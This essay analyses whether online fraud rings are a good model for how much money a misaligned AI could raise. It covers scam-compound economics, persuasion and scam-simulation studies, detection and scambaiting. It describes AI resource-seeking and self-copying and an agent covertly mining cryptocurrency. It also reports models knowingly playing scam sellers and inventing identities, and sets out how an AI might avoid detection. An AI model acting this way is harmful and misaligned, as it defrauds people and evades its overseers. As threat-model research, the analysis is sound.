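# Where the comparison between criminal fraud and a misaligned AI gathering resources breaks down

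## Why are fraud rings used as a model for a misaligned AI that seeks money?

A misaligned AI is an artificial intelligence system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. There are no earnings records for estimating how much money such a system could raise if it acted online for itself and ignored the law, so an estimate has to start from something similar. The closest comparison is probably the fraud ring, a group of people with divided roles who take money by deception as a business. The largest rings work online and across borders, mostly by typing, and governments, think tanks and blockchain analysts publish figures for what they take. If an AI could do what the rings do, their takings might give a rough idea of what it could earn.

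Whether that inference holds depends on how an AI differs from a fraud ring. Most of the differences are hard to see without knowing roughly how a ring operates and which sum people mean by its income.

An AI can have a use for money without having money as its goal. Suppose one system's unintended aim is to make as many paperclips as possible (the stock example in this literature) and another's is to stop its developers from retraining it. These aims are unrelated, but more resources would help with both. Researchers call something an instrumental goal if it is worth getting for the sake of something else. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm* (Marino and Juels, 2025) points out that such goals tend to converge on resources like money, because resources make nearly every final goal easier to reach. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential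 Risk?* (2022) adds computing power to the list, since a system with more of it could run more copies of itself, run faster or train new systems. It gives no figure for how much money a system could get, noting that this depends on the system's starting position, its capabilities, and the constraints and competition it faces. All of this reasoning is about what would be useful to a system, and one whose aim is small and soon satisfied would have little use for much money.

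As early as 2023, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* described what an AI would have to do to sustain and copy itself without help. It would have to make money, "for example through freelance work or cybercrime", exchange the money for computing power, and install itself on new machines.

Most news reports on AI and crime describe a different case, in which criminals use AI as a tool. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes scam operations that used the company's models to translate, write messages and produce social media posts. People ran those scams and kept the money. Some scenarios in the literature fall in between. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a user tells an AI agent (an AI system that takes actions as well as answering questions) to "make me lots of money", and it sets up an illegal pyramid scheme. Marino and Juels imagine a nearly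 identical case, in which an operator tells an agent to grow its cryptocurrency holdings. In both scenarios, a person picks the goal, the AI picks the crime, and the proceeds may well go to the person. By contrast, the AI in the comparison with fraud rings has no human directing it and uses the proceeds for its own aims. The nearest real event that Marino and Juels cite involved gathering a resource but no fraud. Researchers at Alibaba found that an agent they were developing had opened covert network tunnels to mine cryptocurrency, without any instruction to do so.

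### How a large ring works

The best-documented rings operate from scam compounds in Southeast Asia, guarded sites where many workers, often trafficked, run online scams. *Compound Crime* (Amerhauser and Thill, 2025), a report for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, drew on fieldwork by 14 researchers and civil society partners in the region. For *Inside a huge compound on Thailand-Cambodia border where 10,000 workers scammed people*, Wu (2026) toured a complex of about 197 acres at O'Smach in Cambodia. Several rings rent space in a compound of that size, as firms do in an industrial estate.

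The best source on the inside of one ring is *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 145 insiders and maps a division of about 300 people in Myanmar. The division ran romance-baiting scams, which use a fake friendship or romance to lead victims into a fake investment. To find victims, workers message very large numbers of strangers, talk briefly to the few who answer, and drop anyone who seems too poor or too sceptical to be worth the time. They then follow a playbook for weeks or months of conversation, until the victim trusts the fake persona.

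These two stages occupy roughly 260 of the 300 staff, or 87%. The other 40 or so are managers, who handle everything after that. Once a victim is ready to pay, the worker must pass the case to a senior specialist, who steers the victim to a fraudulent investment platform. The platform shows fake gains and sometimes allows a small real withdrawal, and the victim then comes under pressure to put in larger amounts.

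The rings then have to make the money usable by laundering it, which means hiding where it came from. Laundering costs money, and the rings buy much of it from outside providers. Amerhauser and Thill describe "gateway companies" that connect scam operators with launderers, who pass the funds through chains of accounts belonging to money mules, people who receive or forward criminal money for others. These companies have departments and standard procedures, and they settle disputes, such as when a mule runs off with the funds.

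Protection is also a separate business. Landlords, police and armed groups use bribery and violence to keep raids away from the compounds and to keep the workers inside. An AI without a body would need some substitute for both the bribery and the violence.

The remaining money is split among several parties. Some workers earn commissions, though many receive far less than recruiters promised them, and the recruiters take a fee per recruit. Reuters' *Abandoned Cambodian scam hub exposes brutality, banality of fraud* (2026) describes financial statements from O'Smach in which the site's managers charged tenants several thousand dollars a month in rent. At Shwe Kokko, a development on Myanmar's border with Thailand, the developer reportedly keeps 70% of the profit and the militia that controls the area gets 30%, according to Amerhauser and Thill. The militia reportedly gives between a tenth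 and a half of its share to Myanmar's military.

A whole supply chain earns the income attributed to "a ring". An AI that could replace the 260 people at the keyboards would still have to replace, hire or do without everyone else in that chain.

### From a victim's loss to a ring's income

"What fraud earns" can mean three different sums. Most fraud statistics measure or estimate victim losses. Receipts are the part of those losses that reaches the operators. Net income is receipts minus the cost of labour, tools, protection and laundering, and minus whatever the authorities seize.

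In an invented example, a victim loses $100. Banks and exchanges take $5 in ordinary fees, and a money mule steals $10, so the operators receive $85. They pay $20 for workers, $5 for software and accounts, $15 for rent and protection, and $15 for laundering. The police later seize another $5, leaving a net income of $25. A newspaper would report the $100 loss, but the $25 is the relevant figure for how much the ring could invest in growing.

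An AI's costs would be split differently from a human ring's, and that matters more than the invented split itself. An AI would need no wages or dormitories, but it would have to pay for inference, which is running a trained model. It might also need more laundering than a human ring does, or pay more for it, if it could not appear in person at a bank. A ring's ratio of losses to net income therefore does not carry over to an AI, even if the rest of the comparison does.

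*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) gives some idea of how far the harm from a crime can exceed the criminals' income. It models a ten-person ransomware gang, which locks up an organisation's data and demands payment. The gang attempts 200 attacks a year and succeeds in 6.4% of them. Each success causes $800,000 of harm but brings in a ransom of only $165,000. Each member therefore receives about $210,000 a year, or perhaps $150,000 after costs. On these assumptions, a dollar of harm yields about 21 cents of receipts and 15 cents of net income. Fraud should yield more per dollar of harm, since most of what a victim loses is money sent to the criminal, while ransomware also does damage that enriches nobody. But in fraud, too, harm is the largest of the three sums and net income the smallest.

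### The argument and its premises

The comparison comes to this:

1. Fraud rings earn a known sum each year by deceiving people online.
2. An AI can do the same work.
3. So a misaligned AI that ignored the law could earn a share of that sum.

Fraud rings are an appealing model partly because the comparison assumes so little. The market already exists, and Amerhauser and Thill put it at tens of billions of dollars a year, so the AI would not have to invent anything or break into a central bank. Most of the labour is producing text and speech, which language models can do. Distance doesn't seem to be a great handicap either, since scam compounds hold workers from more than 66 countries and target people in Australia, Canada, China, Europe, India and the United States. An AI would therefore not be at much of a disadvantage for lacking a physical location.

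Cryptocurrency makes the comparison even more tempting. Marino and Juels claim that acquiring cryptocurrency is "virtually indistinguishable" from being able to acquire resources in general, because it is so easy to exchange for goods and services. They argue that no bank can halt a payment, payments are hard to reverse, and a blockchain address doesn't name its owner. Smart contracts, programs that live on a blockchain and pay out automatically, would also let a seller of computing power deal with a buyer it neither knows nor trusts. If they are right, an AI that obtained cryptocurrency through fraud could use it for whatever it needed with hardly any further steps.

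The claim is probably too strong. It comes from a position paper and rests on the properties of the technology, not on measurements of what any agent has earned by fraud. Marino and Juels acknowledge that the exchanges where cryptocurrency is turned into ordinary money often require identity checks, that the public ledger helps investigators trace payments, and that the issuers of some coins can freeze them. Fraud rings already take much of their money in cryptocurrency, yet they still rely on an industry of launderers to make it usable. Those launderers would have little to sell if holding cryptocurrency were the same as holding resources. An AI that bought only from sellers who accept cryptocurrency and ask no questions would need launderers less, so the claim may hold for some purchases and not for others.

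There is fairly good evidence that an AI can do the conversational part of a fraud ring's work. In *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), 737 of 1,200 simulated conversations in a marketplace scam ended in payment. Gressel and colleagues had 22 volunteers chat for a week with two partners, a trained person and a language model posing as a person. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. 46% did so for the model and 18% for the person, or about ten people against four. Nobody in the study handed over any money. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, and Gressel and colleagues expect that real scammers would do better.

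There is less evidence about the stages of a scam beyond the conversation with the victim. Gressel and colleagues heard from insiders that syndicates trust only senior staff with the payment stage, and they expect people to keep handling it. They found no ring that had automated a whole scam, mainly because, according to insiders, trafficked labour was still cheaper than a commercial model. That was in 2024 and 2025, when prices were already falling. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of generative AI in cybercrime communities, found almost no discussion of using it to scale up most existing forms of cybercrime, though some romance scammers complained that chatbots were outcompeting them for victims. Neither finding should be given too much weight, because criminals with cheap forced labour have little reason to switch, and an AI acting for itself has no such labour.

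"The same work" also covers more than the stages these experiments tested. Rings use threats to keep their workers and bribes to keep the police away. If part of the income depends on these, an AI that can only type would earn less than its skill at conversation suggests. The premise that the sum is known is also questionable. Amerhauser and Thill warn that published estimates are not comparable because they count different scams, regions and kinds of asset. Most are also estimates of losses or receipts rather than of the net income an AI could spend.

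The conclusion also depends on several premises that the short version leaves out. One is that an AI grows the way a ring does. A ring recruits, trains and houses people, whereas an AI would start more instances (running copies of the same model) for as long as it could pay for the compute, meaning the hardware and running time they need. Another is that both spend the proceeds in similar ways. Bosses buy villas and property abroad, and an AI that bought neither could reinvest a larger share of its income. But that assumes money is what limits its growth. If the limit is compute, and sellers want to verify who their customers are, a dollar from fraud may be worth less to an AI than to a crime boss.

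What fraud rings earn today is limited by the need to hide from the police and the money they spend doing so. An AI cannot go to prison, but its operators, its suppliers and the machines it runs on are all within some authority's reach, so it is not obvious whether punishment would limit an AI more or less than a ring. The argument also assumes that the victims are people. As AI agents begin to buy and pay on their users' behalf, a dishonest AI might find targets that no human ring has had, in which case the present fraud market would not be an upper limit on what it could earn.

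The last assumption is that the market stays the same when the AI enters it. Estimating the AI's income as a share of current fraud proceeds is reasonable for one small newcomer, but much less so for thousands of instances at once. They would compete with the rings, with each other and with whatever AI tools the rings have bought by then, for victims who have limited money and may grow more suspicious.

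## How much does it help that an AI can run many copies of itself?

A fraud ring needs roughly twice as many people to hold twice as many conversations, while a misaligned AI needs only more compute. This is probably the AI's biggest advantage over a ring. How much money the advantage is worth depends on whether the number of conversations a ring can hold limits its income.

### A worker and an instance

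If a trained worker escapes, a fraud ring has to train a replacement, whereas a new instance of the AI has all of the model's training from the start. If one instance finds a better way to answer a doubtful victim, the AI can add it to every other instance's instructions the same day.

Gressel and colleagues report that workers in the compounds manage dozens of conversations at a time. An AI could give each victim a separate copy of itself, at any hour and in any language the model writes well. Being available at any hour helps less than it seems, because victims sleep and go to work. A romance-baiting scam takes weeks mostly because people are slow to trust a stranger. More copies would let an AI run more of these scams at once, but wouldn't make any of them much shorter.

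Fraud rings use guards to keep their members loyal. It is harder to judge whether an AI's copies would be loyal to each other. They don't need to be paid, and if they all share an aim like making paperclips, they have no obvious reason to steal from each other. But if each copy aims to keep itself running, they are rivals for the same compute. No one knows which kind of aim a misaligned AI would have.

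Saving on wages would not by itself make an AI much richer than a fraud ring. In the invented example of a $100 loss, free labour would raise the ring's net income only from $25 to $45. To earn ten or a hundred times as much, the AI would have to take money from many more people.

A crude estimate is that each worker brings in something like $100,000 a year. Amerhauser and Thill put the market at tens of billions of dollars a year, and Megan Squire, in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, cites a UN estimate that compounds in Southeast Asia and elsewhere have forced hundreds of thousands of trafficked people to run online scams. Dividing $20 billion among 500,000 workers would give $40,000 each, while dividing $60 billion among 200,000 would give $300,000. The workforce figure leaves out people who came willingly, which pushes the result up, and the money is losses or receipts, not net income.

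Even an exact figure for revenue per person would be an average, and it would be wrong to multiply it by the number of AI instances. At $100,000 per person, a division of 300 people brings in $30 million a year, but that money also depends on the rest of the supply chain and on having enough people to message. An extra 10,000 instances wouldn't necessarily bring in another $1 billion.

### What a conversation costs

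Squire, of the security company F-Secure, tested whether off-the-shelf models would write the seller's messages in a common marketplace scam. The seller offers free patio furniture, asks for a $70 delivery fee in advance, and never delivers. If the buyer hesitates, the seller can ask for $35 now and $35 on delivery. Squire gave ten models these instructions without using the word "scam" or any trick to get around their safety training. In each conversation, the same model also played the buyer, in one of four versions. Each pairing ran 30 times, for 1,200 conversations in all.

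| Buyer | What it took to make the buyer pay | Paid, where the model played the seller |
|---|---|---|
| Credulous | Somewhere to send the money | 89% |
| Progressive | Delivery within a day or two, and terms that didn't change | 87% |
| Cautious | Something to lower the risk, such as paying half now | 92% |
| Guarded | A sign that the seller was a real person who could be found again | 21% |

In 737 of the 1,200 conversations, or 61%, the buyer paid in advance. xAI's Grok refused every time, and Meta's Muse often dropped the role to warn the buyer. The other eight models played the seller in nearly every conversation. When a model played along, the buyer paid 73% of the time, usually by the third turn. In 133 of the conversations where the buyer paid, the seller had recognised the scam and taken the money anyway. We assume that an AI that ignored the law would be willing to play the seller,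 so the refusals are little evidence of how it would do, and the 73% is the more relevant figure.

The guarded buyer had a rule against sending money to strangers but still paid in 50 of 236 played conversations. Of those payments, 46 went to three models that made up identities: Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM. Kimi invented a phone number in 16 conversations, and the buyer paid in all 16. The simulation allowed no phone calls, so the buyer couldn't ring the number and find out it was false, as a real buyer could have.

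Running both sides of all 1,200 conversations cost at most $18.12, or about 1.5 cents each. The break-even point follows directly:

$70 ÷ $0.015 ≈ 4,700

One $70 payment in about 4,700 conversations would cover the tokens. Many of the simulated buyers paid only the $35 half, and at that price it would take one payment in about 2,300 conversations. A scammer could break even with fewer payments than this, because they would pay only for the seller's half of the conversation. Success didn't require an expensive model either. DeepSeek cost at most a tenth of a cent per conversation, and buyers paid in 104 of its 120 conversations.

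The 61% doesn't measure how often people would pay. Squire's buyers were told to want the furniture and to be willing to pay for delivery, and their instructions mentioned "a simulation harness". Since each model played against itself, a high score could come from a persuasive seller or a gullible buyer. The experiment also covered only one scam, at one price, in English.

The break-even figure is much more robust. If real people paid 500 times less often than the simulated buyers, or about once in 800 conversations, the tokens would cost about $12 for every $70 payment. A romance-baiting conversation lasts for weeks and would use far more tokens, but even at a thousand times the cost, each one would come to $15.

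But a conversation costs more than its tokens. Squire left out the marketplace accounts, the listings and the accounts that receive the money. Suppose, for illustration, that a marketplace account costs $10 and the marketplace removes it after 50 conversations. This adds 20 cents to each conversation, more than ten times the cost of the tokens, so the AI now needs about one conversation in 330 to end in a payment to break even. If only one in 800 did, it would lose around $100 for every $70 it took in, even though its labour is almost free.

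### How persuasive each copy is

Copying would be worth more if each copy were also better at the job than the worker it replaced. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments comparing how well AI systems and skilled people persuade human participants. The first three measured changes in participants' views on British policy questions, and AI systems beat ordinary members of the public, elite competitive debaters and professional canvassers. None of the 318 individual results for the public and debaters exceeded the AI average.

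In the fourth experiment, participants chatted with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers, who earned £140 an hour and came from a firm that had spent seven years fundraising for Save the Children. A control group chatted with an AI about an unrelated topic. Everyone then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

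Two other results bear more directly on fraud. Participants could barely tell true claims from false ones, and false claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones. An AI would therefore lose little by lying, at least where the listener couldn't check its claims.

The other result is less encouraging for a scammer, because most of the AI's advantage seems to have come from writing so much so quickly. The elite debaters wrote about 54 words per message in about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had had extra coaching. Participants also found the slower AI more human. An AI posing as a lonely stranger on a dating app would give itself away by sending 300 words in under a second, so it would probably have to sacrifice much of this advantage. In the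 trial by Gressel and colleagues, a model kept an advantage while posing as a person, but only over lightly trained rivals.

Donating £1 is also very different from handing over one's savings. The participants had volunteered for paid studies, the money was a bonus that the researchers had just given them, and the recipient was a well-known charity. A fraudster has to find people who will talk at all, then win enough trust that they send their own money to an account chosen by a stranger. The effect on donations had also disappeared when the researchers offered the participants another £1 about four and a half months later. That hardly matters for a scam that is over in three messages, but it might matter for one that needs its victim to keep paying. Repeated conversations could sustain the effect, but the researchers did not test this.

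There is good evidence that a single instance can match a skilled person in a text conversation, at very little cost, but much less evidence that this skill carries over to dealing with large sums and suspicious strangers.

### What copies do not multiply

Each extra copy of an AI lets it hold more conversations. A scam also needs someone who might pay, an account that the platform hasn't closed, and a way to receive the money. If a fraud ring's money mules can take in only 1,000 payments a month, holding a thousand times as many conversations won't raise that number until the ring finds more mules.

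People who study cybercrime tend to think these other inputs matter more than the talking or the coding. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas name the dull work of administration, cashing out and managing customers as a key barrier to growth for many criminal businesses. They read cybercrime forums up to July 2026 and found some talk of AI agents taking over routine chores, but no transformation of how the businesses run. They also noticed much more discussion of phone farms, collections of physical handsets used to run many accounts. Technology companies had begun to restrict accounts by device, so forum users wanted more handsets, which an AI can't get by copying itself.

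The supply of victims is a different kind of limit, because an AI can't buy more of them. Suppose a million people would each fall for a certain scam once, and each instance of the AI contacts 10,000 of them a year at random. In a year, ten instances would defraud about 95,000 people. A hundred would defraud about 632,000, because more of their messages would go to people another instance had already defrauded. A thousand would defraud nearly all of the million. The number of victims per instance would fall from about 9,500 to 6,300 and then to 1,000.

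Copies that shared a list of contacts could avoid the overlap and reach people faster. A hundred of them could then contact the whole million in a year, but the next 900 would have nobody left to contact.

Cheap conversation might, however, increase the total that fraud can earn. If a conversation costs a cent or two, an AI could profitably talk to people whom fraud rings drop as too poor or too sceptical, including those who would pay only $35 or only once in a thousand tries. This is the strongest reason to think that an AI could earn more than a share of what rings earn today, but it holds only if accounts and payment channels are cheap enough to use on such people.

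The forums give some idea of what happens when many sellers get cheap automation at once. Hughes and colleagues began with nearly 98,000 discussion threads that touched on AI, and later extended the sample to about 175,000. They describe a cycle in some low-profit schemes, such as filling websites with generated text to earn advertising money. As the return on each unit falls, operators use AI to produce more units, which pushes the return down again. They think some of these schemes may become unprofitable or support only a few operators. By 2026, forum users seemed to treat help from AI as normal and complained that they couldn't make money from their finished projects.

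The same thing seems to be happening in romance fraud and in the sale of sexual chat under false identities. Operators on the forums complained about competition from chatbots and said that people had grown warier of anything that looked automated. A few had moved to slower, more personal conversations at higher prices, and one user advised another to stress that the woman was real and to charge more. If this pattern is general, an AI that floods a market with cheap conversation makes proof of a human being more valuable, which the AI can only fake. Squire's guarded buyer was asking for much the same proof.

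This evidence comes from open forums, where people complain and boast, and closed professional groups may be doing better. The schemes that saturated fastest were also small, often worth a few hundred dollars a week. A large investment scam might be able to grow further before it ran out of victims.

An AI in control of all its instances would have one advantage over the forum users. Each user gains by sending more messages, though together they make the public more suspicious. A single AI would be hurt by the suspicion its own instances caused, so it would have a reason to hold some of them back. But restraint helps only if others also hold back, and the rings would still be operating, with AI tools of their own.

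### When one detection exposes many instances

Three hundred copies of one model may well make the same mistake, whereas three hundred human workers following the same instructions make different ones. A defender who learns to recognise the copies' shared mistake can then look for it everywhere.

In a small example from Squire's experiment, the sellers invented 33 phone numbers, all in the 555 range that American films and television use for fictional numbers. Kimi and DeepSeek, which come from different developers, both did this. A marketplace that knew about the habit could search all its messages for 555 numbers at once. Similarly, Hughes and colleagues report that heavy use of AI had made posts on the forums oddly alike. Users of the more technical forums claimed to recognise AI-written code by its style, although nobody checked how often they were right.

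Suppose that each of 300 instances has a 1% chance per month of getting caught. If the instances have nothing in common, the AI loses about three of them in a month. But if they share a trait that lets a defender who catches one find and block the rest, the AI will probably lose all 300 in the first month, because the chance that at least one gets caught is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. Adding instances makes losing all of them more likely, since each gives the defender another chance to discover the trait.

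Real cases should fall somewhere between these extremes. A language model can vary its wording far more than a ring's scripts do, and Hughes and colleagues expect this to weaken defences that search for repeated text. An AI that noticed the problem could also correct every instance at once. Human rings have shared weaknesses too, since a single raid can close a compound with thousands of workers. No published experiment seems to have measured how often exposing one AI scammer leads to the exposure of others running on the same model. The size of the effect is therefore unknown, but 300 instances are still less safe from exposure than 300 independent criminals would be.

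### Defenders can run copies too

Scambaiters pose as victims to waste a scammer's time and draw out details such as bank accounts. People did this by hand for years, which limited how many scammers they could keep busy. A language model removes that limit for the defender just as it does for the scammer.

*The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of an exchange between a scammer and a scambaiter in which both sides use AI. The scammer doesn't know whether it is talking to a victim or a baiter, and revises its opinion after each reply. If it grows confident that it is talking to a victim, it moves from building trust to telling its story, then to asking for money, and finally to revealing where to send it. The baiter tries to pass as a victim until that last stage, when it can report the mule account, which the scammer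 then has to replace.

The scammer loses one payment if it drops a real victim, but it loses an account if it trusts a baiter. Screening more carefully protects its accounts but slows the scam down and drops some real victims. In the simulations, scamming became unprofitable once baiters made up more than a certain share of the people the scammer talked to.

A much simpler version of this trade-off shows why such a threshold exists. Let *g* be what the scammer gains from a real victim, *c* the cost of losing an account, and *r* the share of baiters among the conversations that reach the payment stage. On average, each of these conversations earns

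(1 − *r*)*g* − *rc*

which is negative once *r* is greater than *g* ÷ (*g* + *c*). If a victim pays $70 and a lost account costs $630, the scam loses money once baiters make up more than 10% of those conversations. If a victim pays $10,000, the threshold is about 94%. Baiting therefore does the most damage to small scams that depend on volume, which are the ones that cheap instances make attractive. An AI might respond by going after fewer and richer victims, as the rings do now, where its low labour costs would matter less.

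Satyam and colleagues also find that the defender comes out ahead when both sides improve at the same pace. That result comes from a simulation under their baseline assumptions, not from a trial against working scammers. Baiters run short of resources too, because they need believable identities, and a scammer who recognises one can ignore it from then on.

Another defence is to make the scammer's software waste tokens. *Your Token Is Gone* (Xing, Wang and Yu, 2026) describes a system that answers a suspected AI scammer with a harmless request that takes a lot of computing and produces nothing useful. One such request concerns the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. The scammer's software tries to answer, checks its work, finds it inadequate and starts again. Over 50 rounds, this used between 568 and 2,487 times as many tokens as a conversation without such a request,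 depending on how the software divided up its work.

If Squire's conversations could grow by the largest of those factors, each would cost about $37 instead of 1.5 cents. A trap in one conversation out of a hundred would then raise the average cost to about 39 cents, and the AI would need one $70 payment in about 180 conversations to cover its tokens. But the scammer would have to cooperate for 50 rounds, and Squire's buyers usually paid by the third round. A seller of patio furniture also has no reason to discuss unrelated topics such as the Riemann hypothesis, and limiting the length of each conversation would remove most of the cost. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that a scammer can set such limits or simply leave. An AI that did either would sometimes abandon a real victim who was slow or liked to chat, so the defence would still cost it something, though probably much less than those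 factors suggest.

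## What does an AI lose by being unable to use violence or bribe officials in person?

Fraud rings use violence to keep workers in the compounds, and also to make other criminals honour their deals and to frighten partners out of stealing. An AI without a body can't beat anyone or take an official out to dinner before offering a bribe.

The AI doesn't need to guard its own instances, so it has no use for most of the violence in scam compounds. But it would still need people to hold bank accounts, show identity documents and run errands, and it would have little power to make them comply.

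### The Prince Group case

In October 2025, US prosecutors charged Chen Zhi, the founder and chairman of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group, with conspiracy to commit wire fraud and money laundering. According to the US Department of Justice's *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced Labor Scam Compounds*, the group held hundreds of trafficked workers behind high walls and barbed wire and made them run fake cryptocurrency investments. Prosecutors allege that Chen kept photographs of beatings and ledgers showing which scheme ran in which room. He allegedly talked with subordinates about beating people who "caused trouble", and in one case specified that they should not be "beaten to death".

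The indictment also alleges that Chen and his executives bribed public officials and used their political influence in several countries to keep the police from interfering. They spent some of the proceeds on yachts, private jets, holiday homes and a Picasso. The US Treasury's *U.S. and U.K. Take Largest Action Ever Targeting Cybercriminal Networks* attributes at least ten compounds and more than 100 shell and holding companies to the group.

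On the day prosecutors unsealed the indictment, they also filed a civil forfeiture suit, which is a suit against the property itself, for about 127,271 bitcoin. The US government already had the coins, which were then worth about $15 billion.

No US court has tried the charges, and Prince Group rejects the allegations (Young, Davies and Yan, 2026, *US Slaps New Round of Sanctions on Cambodia's Prince Group*). In January 2026, Cambodia arrested Chen at Beijing's request, extradited him to China and revoked his citizenship, according to UA.News' *US imposes sanctions over scam centres in Southeast Asia*. His extradition did not end the US indictment or the forfeiture case in Brooklyn (Davis+Gilbert, 2026, *Byteing Back*). In March, Chen's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the forfeiture claim, arguing that the government can't link the coins to any crime. Prosecutors replied that he has no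 standing in the case. Dozens of other parties also claim the coins, according to VnExpress' *Bí ẩn 127.000 Bitcoin giữa ông trùm Chen Zhi và chính phủ*.

### Holding workers and hiding buildings

The UN human rights office reached similar conclusions about the whole industry in February 2026, after interviewing people who had been inside the compounds. Mishra's *UN report exposes torture, rape in Southeast Asia’s multi-billion-dollar scam centres* summarises its findings. At least 300,000 people work in scam operations across Southeast Asia. Every victim the office interviewed had suffered or witnessed mistreatment amounting to torture, and managers often tortured low-performing teams in front of the others at morning assemblies. One Thai victim had to bring in $9,500 a day to avoid fines, beatings or sale to another compound.

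This violence mostly serves to get cheap work out of people who would otherwise leave. Hansen (2026), in *Inside the economics of Southeast Asia’s scam centers*, reports the pay in one compound as described by Akshit, a former bank worker from India whose recruiter had sold him for $5,000. Each member of his team received $800 for meeting a monthly target of $10,000. Akshit guessed that 40% of the people in his compound worked there willingly and earned about $5,000 a month, though Hansen suspects that he exaggerated. If both pay figures are roughly right, a willing worker cost about six times as much as a coerced one who only just met the target.

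Hansen argues that forced labour makes the compounds profitable despite what they spend on housing, food, security and managers. But some of those costs exist only because the labour is forced, since a compound whose workers were free to leave would need fewer guards and lower walls. An AI would avoid these costs as well as the wages.

Much of the bribery protects the same buildings. Local police can hardly miss a site where thousands of people live behind barbed wire, so the operators have to pay them to tolerate it. Victims told the UN office that they had seen police enter compounds and collect money from managers. Others described immigration officers who hurried them through the airport and seemed to be working with the recruiters.

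Sometimes the person who protects scammers is also their landlord. In *Treasury Sanctions Cambodian Senator Kok An and Scam Center Network Defrauding Americans*, the US Treasury accuses a sitting senator of owning compounds across Cambodia, renting them to scammers and supplying the scammers with uniformed guards.

Operators may keep paying bribes after their operation closes. Hundreds of scam centres in Cambodia have closed since January 2026, but Nathan Paul Southern, an investigator whom Hansen interviewed, said that most of the Prince Group closures were not raids. Instead, the police told the operators to leave "but keep us paid". The police did raid Akshit's compound, but someone had already tipped off the owners, who moved the workers to a hotel. Some compounds are reportedly filling up again. The payments seem to have bought the operators a chance to reopen, though the police may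 simply have been extorting people who could hardly complain.

An AI with no compound would avoid most of this expense. In the invented example of a $100 loss, free labour raised net income from $25 to $45, and also saving the $15 spent on rent and protection would raise it to $60. This figure excludes whatever the AI would pay to protect the machines it runs on, which also need a physical location.

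### Do online criminals need violence to trust each other?

Criminals can't sue a partner who cheats them. In *The Sicilian Mafia* (1993), the sociologist Diego Gambetta argued that the Mafia's main product was a substitute for the courts. He quotes a cattle breeder who expects the butcher to cheat him and knows that the butcher expects the same of him. They both pay a third man, whom neither would dare to cross, to guarantee the sale. On this view, the people who sell protection need not run the trades they protect.

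The scam industry fits this description well. US officials say that Zhao Hui, a Cambodian national, leased a compound from Prince Group and paid Chen protection fees, according to Newsroom America's *Treasury Sanctions Cambodian Scam Center Operator and Burma Militia Commanders* (2026). In Myanmar, they accuse the Democratic Karen Benevolent Army, a militia, of guarding compounds and joining in the violence against the people held there. The cybersecurity news site The Record reports that the leaders of another militia, the Karen National Army, traffic people into their territory and sell utilities to the scam centres.

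But an illegal market can run without protection by violent men. In *Disorganized Crime* (1983), the economist Peter Reuter studied illegal gambling and loansharking in New York and found many small competing businesses and much less violence than the Mafia's reputation suggested. He argued that the businesses stayed small partly because any employee could inform on the owner, so owners hired few people and told them little.

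An AI avoids this limit for work its own instances can do, because adding a thousand instances adds no human who could inform on it. Each person it hires would still be a potential informant.

Online criminals have even less use for violence, since they often don't know their partners' names or where they live. Instead, sellers on cybercrime forums build a reputation under a nickname, administrators expel cheats, and a trusted third party can hold the buyer's money in escrow until the goods arrive. The sociologist Jonathan Lusthaus describes these practices in *Industry of Anonymity* (2018), for which he interviewed hundreds of investigators, security specialists and former offenders. An AI could take part in them on much the same terms as a human, because the other members judge a nickname by its record.

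Large marketplaces now offer such guarantees to the scam industry. The US Treasury has sanctioned one of them, the Chinese-language platform Xinbi Guarantee (*Treasury Cracks Down on Transnational Criminal Organization Behind Cyber Scam Operations*). These platforms make violence less necessary, but customers have to trust the platform not to steal their deposits or hand its records to the police. A ring with armed allies might be able to deter the theft or recover its money.

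Even an AI that could use violence would need to know whom to threaten. According to VnExpress, hackers broke into Prince Group's bitcoin-mining operation in December 2020 and took 127,272 bitcoin, then worth $3.5 billion, in about two hours. Over the following years, Chen and his company sent some 1,500 messages asking the hackers to return the coins and promising a reward, but nobody answered. The US government later announced that it held almost exactly that many bitcoin, and it has not explained how it got them. If the allegations against Chen are true, he had guards, torturers and friends in several governments, but they couldn't help him because he couldn't find the thief.

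Lusthaus also gives some reason to doubt that escrow and nicknames are enough. He found that many of the more serious cybercriminals prefer to work with people they know offline, and that some depend on corrupt local officials. Reputation works best for standard goods such as stolen card numbers, where a buyer can start small and check each delivery. It protects less well when a partner controls a large sum or plans one last profitable theft before retiring. So online criminals can trade without violence, but that is weaker evidence that an AI could rely on people to look after its money.

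### The people an AI would still need

Fraud rings need people with legal identities even when the whole scam happens online. In the Kok An case, US investigators found people in the United States who took bank transfers from victims, promised to invest the money in cryptocurrency, and sent it to accounts in Cambodia. At least $1.3 million went to one businessman's accounts. Eight people have pleaded guilty. Prosecutors allege that a similar network in Brooklyn moved millions of dollars from more than 250 victims for Prince Group.

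More senior helpers own companies and talk to banks. Treasury officials allege that two of Chen's assistants arranged large wire transfers and that another associate smuggled cash in bulk. They say corporate documents name Karen Chen, who oversaw group companies in Singapore, Taiwan and Mauritius, as the ultimate owner of many companies that Prince Group controlled. Police arrested her at Changi Airport in Singapore on 5 November 2026. *Woman linked to Cambodia-based scam syndicate Prince Holding Group to be charged* (Singh, 2026) reports that investigators believe several companies she directed belonged to Chen Zhi. According to Báo Gia Lai's *Mỹ mở rộng trừng phạt mạng lưới doanh nghiệp*, the US sanctioned the wife of Chen Bo, a businessman linked to the group, the same day and accused her and another person of holding property and businesses for him in Japan and Cambodia.

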